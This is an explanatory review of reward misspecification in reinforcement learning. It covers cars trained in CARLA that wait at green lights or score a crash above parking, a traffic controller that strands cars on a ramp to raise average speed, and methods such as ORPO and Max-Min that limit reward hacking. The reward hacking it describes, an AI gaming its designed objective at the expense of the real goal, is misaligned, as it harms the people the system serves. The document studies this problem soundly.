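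Part of this disagreement could be noise. Each ranking is based on ten runs per reward, and if many rewards perform almost equally well, their order is partly luck. Comparing two repeats of the same setup would show how much. But noise cannot explain the largest differences. The team retrained the agents 1,000 times on a reward that gave −1 in three of the four states and 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. The average total was between about 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

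### Thirty experts and one hour

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher, all of whom had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 worked on a four-by-four one.

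Nearly all the experts (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score. The team calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and counted how often it kept the agent fed. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task, so a better algorithm or a longer training run would not have helped.

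The main cause was a habit of judging each state on its own. According to the transcripts, 83% of the experts reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and the other two states fell in between. One of them chose 1 for the best state, −1 for the worst, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. These values rank the individual states reasonably, but the algorithm maximises their sum over time, and the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that does so collects 0.3 on most of its 200 steps. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes to get it will become thirsty before it arrives about 61% of the time, and then it loses a point on every step of the way back.

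Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. A similar oversight causes many of the driving rewards in the audit to rank crashing above staying parked.

Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The team retrained all of each expert's rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. It counted the final choice as overfitted if a discarded reward beat it with any of the three by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 attempts, or four steps per attempt. This test is looser than the formal definition because it ignores the algorithm and settings the expert used. It can show that a discarded reward worked better in another setup, but not that the chosen one worked better in the expert's own, so the 68% may include some experts who simply chose badly.

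Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two versions of the reward. One defines the task and stays fixed, so that researchers can compare algorithms fairly. The other helps a particular algorithm learn, and counts as one of that algorithm's settings.

### A car that waited at green lights

Training one driving policy in the CARLA simulator can take a day or more, so few laboratories could compare thousands of driving rewards. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards and found that which one worked better depended on how they trained the policy.

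One example is the reward used to train Roach, a driving system that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. This constant feedback makes learning easier, but the rules can also limit how well the car learns to drive, because it is rewarded for matching their values even when those values are wrong.

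Some Roach cars learned to stop at green traffic lights. A related system called Think2Drive has a speed term that shows why. In the reconstruction by Jaeger and colleagues, it is

$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{target}}|}{7.5}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\text{target}}$ the desired speed, both in metres per second. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns 1 point per step, the same as a car that drives perfectly on an open road. When the light turns green and the desired speed rises to, say, 6, the stationary car still earns 0.2. If the light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves averages 0.87 points per step from this term. A car that drives on can earn at most 0.13 more, and it risks a collision.

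In CARLA, lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car could wait out the green and go on collecting points. Jaeger and colleagues show a Roach car doing this after about 2 million training samples. With more training, many cars no longer did this, but one fully trained car still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then accelerated to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues write that the car was presumably trying to catch the next red. This explanation is less certain than the one for the full stop, because slowing before a junction could also be caution.

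### One reward in place of many

The alternative that Jaeger and colleagues propose, called CaRL like the system they trained on it, rewards only progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step $t$, so a whole trip earns at most 100 points. Each soft penalty $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 while the car obeys the corresponding rule. The factor for speeding falls from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it, and the factor for driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes is 0. A car that swerves into the oncoming lane to avoid a pedestrian therefore earns nothing for the distance it covers there, but it keeps the points it already has.

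Serious faults, such as a collision, leaving the road or running a red light, end the trip, so the agent can't earn any more reward. The terminal penalty $T$, an extra deduction at that moment, is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other faults.

The reward design follows three principles. The total reward is finite, so a car cannot collect points forever by waiting at a light. The reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how. The policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the benchmark's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

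CaRL departs from the second principle with one soft penalty, which reduces the reward as the car moves away from the centre of its lane. The driving audit criticised this kind of shaping. Jaeger and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the car still learns to drive but does not follow lanes.

Which reward produced the higher driving score depended on the mini-batch size, the number of driving samples that PPO averages over each time it adjusts the network. With mini-batches of 256 samples, cars trained on the Roach reward scored 34 and cars trained on CaRL scored 21. With mini-batches of 1,024, the Roach cars scored 2 and the CaRL cars scored 38. Each figure is an average over five training runs. An engineer who compared the rewards only at the smaller size would have chosen Roach's. If both sizes count equally, Roach averages 18 and CaRL averages 29.5, so the Roach reward meets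 the formal definition of overfitting on these two setups.

The reward was also sensitive to other training settings. It led to a score of 22 with Roach's original settings and 34 with settings from research on Atari video games, but adopting only the Atari learning rate and its schedule lowered the score to 2.

On many routes, the Roach cars with large mini-batches learned to stand still, which earned good rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more samples smooths the updates, making it harder for training to escape this habit. Lack of training may also have contributed. By the end of the run, these cars had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, and if the total number of samples stayed the same, the larger mini-batches gave PPO a quarter as many updates.

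Large mini-batches make it practical to collect data on many simulators at once. With 300 million samples and mini-batches of 16,384, CaRL reached a driving score of 64. The paper compares this with a score of 22 for a Roach car trained on only 10 million samples with its original settings. In the smaller experiments, with each reward at its better mini-batch size, CaRL scored 38 and Roach 34. Most of CaRL's advantage therefore comes from the extra training that its simpler reward allowed.

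The same paper also contains a reward that works in only one simulator. To raise its results on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the team added separate terms for comfort, speed and time to collision, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. This gained about 2.5 points on nuPlan but made the cars drive worse in CARLA, where a car can learn to earn comfort points by never setting off. A car cannot learn this in nuPlan because each trip begins at the speed of the human driver in the recording.

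### 49 points for half a route

CaRL's formula is simple enough for the crash-or-park test, which compares a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Driving half the route without infractions earns 50 points, and the collision subtracts 1, leaving 49. The parked car earns 0, and its trip ends after 90 seconds of almost no movement, with no terminal penalty. The crashing car therefore scores higher, as it does under most of the rewards in the audit.

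On the 1 km routes the team generated for training, a car covers 1% of the route in 10 metres, so any crash after that point scores higher than staying parked. For driving and parking to score the same at one crash per 100,000 km, the collision penalty would have to be 10 million points.

Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty small so that, early in training, it does not discourage the car from setting off. The audit proposed raising the penalty as the car improves, but CaRL keeps it at 1.

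The formula has no penalty for delay either. Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor, 0.99 per tenth of a second, to create urgency, so this training setting affects the trade-off between speed and safety. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a car on a 1 km route earns about 0.046 points per step, so the discounted value of driving on is about $0.046/(1-0.99) = 4.6$ points. If the car first waits five seconds, the value drops to $0.99^{50} \times 4.6$, or about 2.8. If it goes at once and crashes immediately with probability $q$, the value is $4.6(1-q) - q$. The two options have equal value when $q$ is about 0.32.

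On these figures, a car would earn more reward by accepting almost a one-in-three chance of a crash than by waiting five seconds. With a discount factor of 0.999 and the whole route ahead, the acceptable chance falls to about 5%. Without discounting, the acceptable chance is zero, because progress is worth the same whenever it comes.

One of the soft penalties changes this result for dangers that can be forecast. Whenever a one-second forecast at constant speed predicts a collision, the car earns only half its points for the next 500 steps, so waiting scores higher even if going would cause no crash. The 32% applies to dangers that the forecast misses, such as a child behind a parked van.

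CaRL's third principle does not prevent this problem. Completing every route without an infraction is the best policy under both CaRL's reward and the driving score, and nearly everyone would agree, but that doesn't settle how a reward ranks the other policies. Most people would put a clean trip first, a parked car second and a crash last, whereas CaRL gives a clean trip 100 points, a crash 49 and a parked car 0. CaRL's reward reproduces this fault from its benchmark, the driving score, which also gives a parked car 0 and a car that crashes halfway a higher score.

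How the reward ranks imperfect policies matters because trained cars are imperfect. After 300 million samples, CaRL still had collisions and completed 82% of its routes' length on average. It had far fewer collisions than Roach and hit other vehicles at about a seventh of the rate, so the faulty ranking did not make it the more dangerous of the two. The benchmark would not have exposed the fault anyway, because staying parked is never the right choice on its routes.

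The nuPlan version of CaRL passes the test, apparently by accident. Trips last 15 seconds, and the original reward gave cars that finished their route early no incentive to avoid crashing in the time left. Jaeger and colleagues found that these cars drove aggressively, so they made 60 of the 100 points depend on avoiding a crash until time runs out. A car that stops at once now gets 60 points, while one that crashes at the halfway point gets 49.6. The margin is small enough that a car crashing about four times for every trip it completes still scores as well on average as one that stops.

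### A different reward for every driver

An engineer who tunes a reward by hand has to retrain after every change to the reward weights. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues avoid this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) by training on many sets of weights at once. In their simulator, Apple's GIGAFLOW, a single neural network controls up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and learns from all their experience. This method, self-play, has also produced strong chess and Go programs.

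The reward has familiar terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The simulator randomly draws each road user's weights for these terms and gives them to the network as an input. As a result, some simulated drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each has to cope with the others without being given their weights. After training, an engineer can set the weights to change how the same network drives. Lowering the weight on red lights, for example, makes it more likely to run them.

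After 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, this produced a policy that beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks with conflicting scoring criteria. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it. With reward weights that put safety first, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. The comparison favours the policy because every other driver in that simulation also had safety-first weights, and the network received the positions of nearby road users directly instead of inferring them from camera images.

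GIGAFLOW's designers must still choose the range of reward weights to draw from before training and the values to use after it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which presents a benchmark for driving policies, describes this as shifting effort from shaping the reward to searching for a good distribution of weights. It also reports that self-play policies with fixed rewards performed differently among copies of themselves than in traffic that followed a standard car-following model. The gap was wider for a reward with terms for comfort and lane alignment than for one that covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road. A fixed reward can therefore be specific to one kind of traffic as well as to one algorithm.

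Jaeger and colleagues add that learning so many driving styles may require more data. GIGAFLOW trained on a trillion samples, while a version of CaRL reached a similar nuPlan score with a billion. The two still used about the same total computation, because GIGAFLOW simulates much faster.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, and published their weights. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route. A collision at $v$ metres per second costs $C(1 + 0.1v)$ points, where the simulator draws $C$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each driver. On a trip with eight waypoints, ignoring the small terms for lane keeping and comfort, a driver that crashes halfway at 10 metres per second scores $1 - 2C$. For the half of drivers with $C$ below 0.5, this is more than a parked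 car would score. This is deliberate, because the training traffic is meant to include reckless drivers. But even at the most careful setting, $C = 1$, a driver that has two such crashes for every trip it completes scores the same as a parked car.

The weights changed how the cars drove, mostly at low values. Drivers with $C$ below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of drivers would include one of them. Any weight on the penalty for leaving the road had much the same effect if it was above a quarter of the maximum.

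The two Tartu policies scored 29 and 30 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. These low scores are weak evidence against GIGAFLOW, because the Tartu networks were a tenth of the size and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations among the Tartu policies' failures and attributed most of them to a difference between the training and test rules. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, but the training simulator did not.

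In the remaining 16%, the car exploited a loophole. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for touching that line. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the junction on red. The weight on red lights was already at its maximum in these tests, and raising it further would have changed nothing because the cars never touched the line. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red.

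## A traffic controller that kept cars from merging

With more training, many of the Roach cars that had waited at green lights began to drive on. Pan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a simulated highway merge. Small neural networks merged cars onto the highway, while larger networks trained on the same reward kept the cars stopped on the ramp.

The experiment ran in Flow, a research tool built on the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving that makes each car go as fast as it can and slow down when it gets too close to the car in front. A neural network trained with PPO controls the rest. For each car it controls, the network receives the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets that car's acceleration.

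The true objective is short commutes with little hard acceleration. The designed reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Both measures appear to improve when traffic flows.

The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. The larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room for them, so the average speed rose. The average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

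### How a stopped car raises the average speed

Some invented numbers show how both averages can rise at once. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge at 20 metres per second, the highway cars slow from 25 to 22. If the ramp cars stop, the highway cars stay at 25. The mean speeds are

$$\frac{20 \times 22 + 2 \times 20}{22} = 21.8 \quad\text{(merging)} \qquad \frac{20 \times 25 + 2 \times 0}{22} = 22.7 \quad\text{(stopped)}$$

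Now suppose that every trip is 1 km long, and that the controller holds the ramp cars until their trips take 300 seconds. The mean trip times in seconds are

$$\frac{20 \times 45.5 + 2 \times 50}{22} = 45.9 \quad\text{(merging)} \qquad \frac{20 \times 40 + 2 \times 300}{22} = 63.6 \quad\text{(stopped)}$$

Stopping the two ramp cars removes 40 metres per second from the total speed, however long they wait, because a speed cannot fall below zero. The highway cars add 60 metres per second to the total. Trip time, however, has no upper limit. If the ramp cars' trips took 3,000 seconds each, the mean trip would take more than five minutes, but the mean speed during the wait would still be 22.7 metres per second.

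Stopping the ramp cars can improve the true objective. In this example, it shortens the mean trip as long as the ramp cars' own trips take less than about 105 seconds. However, the speed reward is the same for a hold that meets this limit as for an indefinite one.

The designed reward was the same for every network, so the small networks probably merged because they were worse at maximising it. In Jueng's grid, an agent fell into a pit because training missed the best policy under its reward, whereas here missing that policy kept traffic moving. An engineer who tested the speed reward on a small network would have approved it, and might then have trained a larger network to improve the result.

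### Nine rewards, five failures

The merge scenario used one of nine misspecified rewards that Pan and colleagues built across four simulated tasks. The other three tasks were setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and playing River Raid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

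| Task | Fault in the designed reward | True reward fell? | Abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
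| River Raid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped sharply and the designed reward jumped once the networks passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not predict them. A sudden change makes sense for the merge because a car has few options between joining the highway and staying off it. A car that crept into fast traffic would probably slow the others more than one that merged briskly.

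The other four rewards did no comparable harm as the networks grew. Two of them gave too little weight to one consideration, acceleration in traffic and health in the epidemic, but the larger networks still did acceptably on the true objective. In River Raid, one designed reward encouraged the agent to survive without shooting, while the true objective was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less, but they also steered better, survived longer and scored by passing checkpoints.

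Both River Raid results need some qualification. Some of the agents rewarded for not shooting found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. With the reward that tolerated jerky movement, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, it rose at first and then fell.

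The insulin failure depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues used the objective of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles in the insulin task, with health as the true objective and a proxy distorted by the cost of insulin.

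The researchers chose the faults in these nine rewards, so five failures out of nine doesn't indicate how often real rewards fail. The four null results show that a wrong weight or a substitute measure can be harmless, even for the largest networks tested.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than network size. In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps gave the controller finer control, but the true reward fell while the designed reward stayed about the same. More frequent infection testing in the epidemic task had a similar but weaker effect. These two results are less clear examples of reward hacking than the merge, because the more capable controllers did worse on the true objective without gaining much on the designed one.

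### Good agreement on ordinary driving

Reward hacking happened even when the designed reward was positively correlated with the true one. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 simulated runs of a network, once at the start of training and once when its designed reward was highest. In most of the cases they tested, the correlation was clearly positive. It was lower after training but still high.

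The merge with the speed reward was the exception, with a negative correlation. The cases with negative correlations had the most reward hacking, and pairs with very high correlations had none. Correlation is therefore some guide to the risk of reward hacking, but a positive correlation does not rule it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the merge when they compared the two rewards at individual moments of driving, using a controller that imitates human drivers. The two findings are compatible because a correlation depends on the behaviour sampled and the unit of comparison. When every car is moving, higher speeds mean shorter trips, so the two rewards rise and fall together. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so such stops have almost no influence on the correlation.

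Training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that no human driver shows. The controller can therefore raise its score wherever increasing speed lengthens commutes, as it does by blocking the ramp. A designer who checked the speed reward against thousands of hours of ordinary traffic would have found good agreement with commute times and no sign of the problem.

### Detectors that compare actions

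The true reward may be hard to observe in practice, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could recognise a bad policy without it. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures how much the actions that the two policies would take in the same situation differ. Its score is either the mean or the range of these differences.

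Pan and colleagues report the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. Each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one task. For the merge with the speed reward, the two detectors based on the mean difference reached 53% and 55%, and the one based on the range reached 71%. The mean-based detectors reached 89% on a highway that narrows from four lanes to one. The range-based detector reached 88% on the epidemic task but only 57% on the merge where the reward measured speed near the junction.

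These percentages are rough because the merge set with the speed reward contained only 23 policies, seven of them problematic, which gives 112 pairs to compare. One of the paper's authors labelled the policies, and the benchmark left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. An engineer would also have to choose a detector before knowing which kind of failure to expect. Using a detector's score in training might not help, since Pan and colleagues point out that the policy would learn to evade it.

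### Staying close to a known driver

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by the breakdown in correlation, relative to a base policy such as the controller that imitates human drivers. A designed reward is a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

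This definition gives "badly" a precise meaning, worse than the base policy, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking then depends on which base policy is chosen. If the base policy drives recklessly, a policy that drives slightly less recklessly is not reward hacking. The requirement on the proxy is also weak, since any correlation above zero is enough.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and $G$ its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

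$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time a policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps discounted. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is zero if both policies divide their time identically, and it grows fastest when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does.

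In an invented case with $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations if $\chi^2$ is 0.25. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the base policy spends one moment in 10,000 stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends one in ten, that change alone adds about 100 to $\chi^2$. No plausible gain in speed could make up for it.

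Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which subtracts a penalty based on $\chi^2$ from the proxy reward. Nobody can calculate $\chi^2$ directly for a complex simulator, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates $\chi^2$ from its output.

On the traffic task, the human-like base policy had a true reward of −2.28 thousand. Training on the proxy alone lowered this to −57.38 thousand, about 25 times as bad. ORPO raised it to −1.15 thousand, and training directly on the true reward raised it to −0.93 thousand. ORPO achieved about 84% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

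Penalising differences in actions, as Pan and colleagues' detectors do, worked nearly as well here, with true rewards of −1.29 and −1.33 thousand for two versions, but it failed to improve on the base policy in the insulin and epidemic tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions look almost normal, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that a penalty on actions cannot provide a general guarantee like theirs.

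Each traffic figure is the median of five training runs at the penalty strength that worked best. One variant, which compared only situations and used a different divergence measure, had a respectable median of −1.34 thousand but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one of its runs must have gone very badly.

The guarantee has three gaps. It requires a value for $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. There may also be no policy that satisfies it and is better than the base policy, even when some policy would improve both rewards. Most seriously for vehicles, it covers only policies that stay within situations and actions that occur under the base policy. If the base policy never encountered a fallen power cable, the bound does not apply to a policy that drives up to one.

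### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO trusts one proxy and limits how far the policy can exploit it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. Their method, Max-Min, looks for the policy that does best under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. In the notation above, that worst case has an exact formula:

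$$G_{\text{worst}} = r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

For the invented case with $\chi^2 = 0.25$, this gives 0.14, slightly better than the 0.125 from the earlier bound. Both formulas become positive when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Max-Min can therefore select a different policy from ORPO, but the exact formula does not guarantee improvement for any policy where the earlier bound did not.

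For the traffic task, Liu and colleagues tried several values of the correlation $r$ and chose 0.3, which gave the best worst-case result. The proxy gain $g$ can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and at $r = 0.3$ it must reach 95% of that maximum before the worst case is better than the base policy.

In their tests, Max-Min had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly to be expected, because Max-Min trains on the quantity the test measures. When the team drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels, Max-Min also had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of those levels. The methods' averages moved closer together as the correlation fell.

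A second version, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It produces a readable list of the weights that would hurt the policy most, which could help a designer find the weak point in a reward. The assumption is a limitation in the merge task, where the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and the gap to the next car, but the true reward uses commute time instead of speed. No weighting of the proxy's features can represent a reward that depends on a missing feature, and Linear Max-Min's advantage shrank when the test used the true reward's features.

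Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO policies still entered some situations that never occur under the base policy, because the original method trained its discriminator too little. Training it longer reduced this considerably. They excluded any run that entered such a situation from the worst-case scores and reported the time spent there separately, because the worst possible reward in those situations has no lower limit and would make the score meaningless. But a controller that has found a new way to exploit its reward is likely to be in such a situation.

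### From a simulated ramp to a real one

All of these results come from simulators. The simulated drivers follow a formula and never wave anyone in, and stranded passengers cannot report the problem to the operator. The network receives exact positions and speeds instead of inferring them from cameras. Its reward also covers the traffic as a whole, whereas a car rewarded for its own progress would gain nothing by waiting on the ramp. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a system that manages many cars than to a single self-driving car, and the network size at which merging stopped in Flow does not predict the size at which a real controller would change its behaviour.

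The arithmetic of the averages does carry over, because it does not depend on how the simulator works. Any controller that can raise a fleet's average speed by holding back a few cars has the same incentive. People would soon notice a car that never leaves the ramp, but they might miss a milder version of this fault. In the invented example, if the controller held the two ramp cars only until their trips took 120 seconds, the average trip for all 22 cars would lengthen by about a second and a half. The passengers in the two ramp cars would travel for more than twice as long as they would by merging.

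## Learning to drive by matching a human's path

In imitation learning, engineers train a network to copy human drivers. People drive cars fitted with sensors, and for each recorded moment the network learns to plan the path that the driver then took. Engineers don't have to write a reward for driving, which Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) count as an advantage in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*.

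Training still needs a loss, and the usual one is the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. If a path consists of $K$ points, with $\hat{p}_k$ planned and $p_k$ recorded, a common form is

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{p}_k - p_k \rVert$$

Some versions of the loss square the distance between the planned path and the human's. Others add up the absolute errors forwards and sideways, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) does in one of the five terms of its loss. Neither formula includes pedestrians, kerbs or traffic lights, so a plan that passes half a metre closer to a parked van than the human did has the same loss as one that passes half a metre further away.

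### The average of two safe paths

Suppose an obstacle lies in the middle of a lane. Half the recorded drivers pass it 1.5 m to the left and half pass it 1.5 m to the right. If the network plans a sideways offset of $a$ metres, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1.5)^2 = a^2 + 2.25$$

The loss is smallest at $a = 0$, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. Passing safely on either side has a loss of 4.5, twice the loss of hitting it.

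Absolute errors help a little. Their average is 1.5 for every offset between the two human paths, so the collision no longer has a smaller error than the human paths, but it doesn't have a larger one either. The plan with the smallest average absolute error uses the median in each direction. If 40% of the drivers pass on the left, 40% pass on the right and 20% stop short, the median sideways offset is zero and the median forward distance is that of a driver who keeps going. The best plan under this loss therefore again hits the obstacle, which none of the drivers did.

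A network can avoid this by predicting several possible paths and a probability for each. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several planners that do so.

### How small errors grow

The training data contain only situations that human drivers reached. This can cause compounding error when the network drives. A small error puts the car somewhere slightly different, where the data contain fewer examples of what to do, so the next plan is likely to be worse.

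A short calculation shows how bad it can get. Let a trip have $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the network makes a mistake at any step while it is still on the human's course. In the worst case, the car never recovers, and every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and $T-t+1$ steps are then left, so

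$$\text{expected cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

Ross and Bagnell published a similar bound, $\varepsilon T^2$, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). It also covers mistakes that cluster at the start of the trip. With ten steps a second and one mistake in 10,000 steps, the formula above allows an average of 1.8 seconds off course in a one-minute trip and three minutes, 100 times as much, in a ten-minute trip.

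If the car can always recover within a fixed number of steps, its total error grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. In *LaWanle*, a study of why driving networks fail at simple turns, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that most planners correct their drift on straight roads but often fail to do so inside junctions. They tested a planner called garage inside junctions. When they placed the car where the human had been, its plan strayed more than the allowed distance from the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on from its own positions, its plan strayed that far in 12% of frames.

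### Braking because the car is already braking

A network can also match human driving by relying on the wrong evidence. In a one-minute recording at ten frames a second, the driver might brake once to let a pedestrian cross. The rule "do what the car was doing a tenth of a second ago" would be wrong in only two of the 600 frames, when braking starts and when it ends. The rule would be 99.7% accurate, but a car that followed it would never begin to brake.

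De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a dashboard light visible to the camera comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians, because the light predicts the recorded braking well. They produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games, where adding the previous action to the network's input made the trained networks perform worse. An extra input can therefore reduce the loss while making the driving more dangerous.

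### A planner with no camera

Researchers often test planners trained by imitation on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. They use it for open-loop evaluation, which compares planned paths with the recorded ones without letting the planner move the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

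*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a planner whose only input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The planner receives no information about the road or the traffic. It is a network with about 283,000 adjustable weights, and it plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

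The small network's average path error was 0.29 m, about a fifth lower than the 0.37 m of VAD-Base, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. UniAD, another well-known planner, had an error of 1.03 m. The small network's error was 0.97 m with past positions alone, 0.35 m with acceleration and velocity added, and 0.29 m with the command added as well. The command is derived from the recording and is "left" whenever the human's car moves more than 2 m to the left in the next three seconds. It therefore contains some information about the path the network has to predict, though UniAD and VAD receive it too.

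VAD-Base had fewer collisions, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision check is also crude, because it divides the scene into half-metre squares. About 2% of the human drivers' paths count as collisions on this grid, although the drivers hit nothing. With 0.6 m squares, the figure is 3%.

Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and expect planners with cameras to be much safer. Their result is a criticism of the test, because it shows that a planner with no way to detect pedestrians can reach one of the lowest path errors on nuScenes.

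Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced much of this to the data. In 73.9% of nuScenes, the car drives straight. Holding the current speed and direction gives an average error of 0.83 m, better than a version of UniAD that does not receive the car's speed. They also objected that the small network's input included a path a human had already driven. Without that path, the network still matched the leading planners, with an error of 0.35 m.

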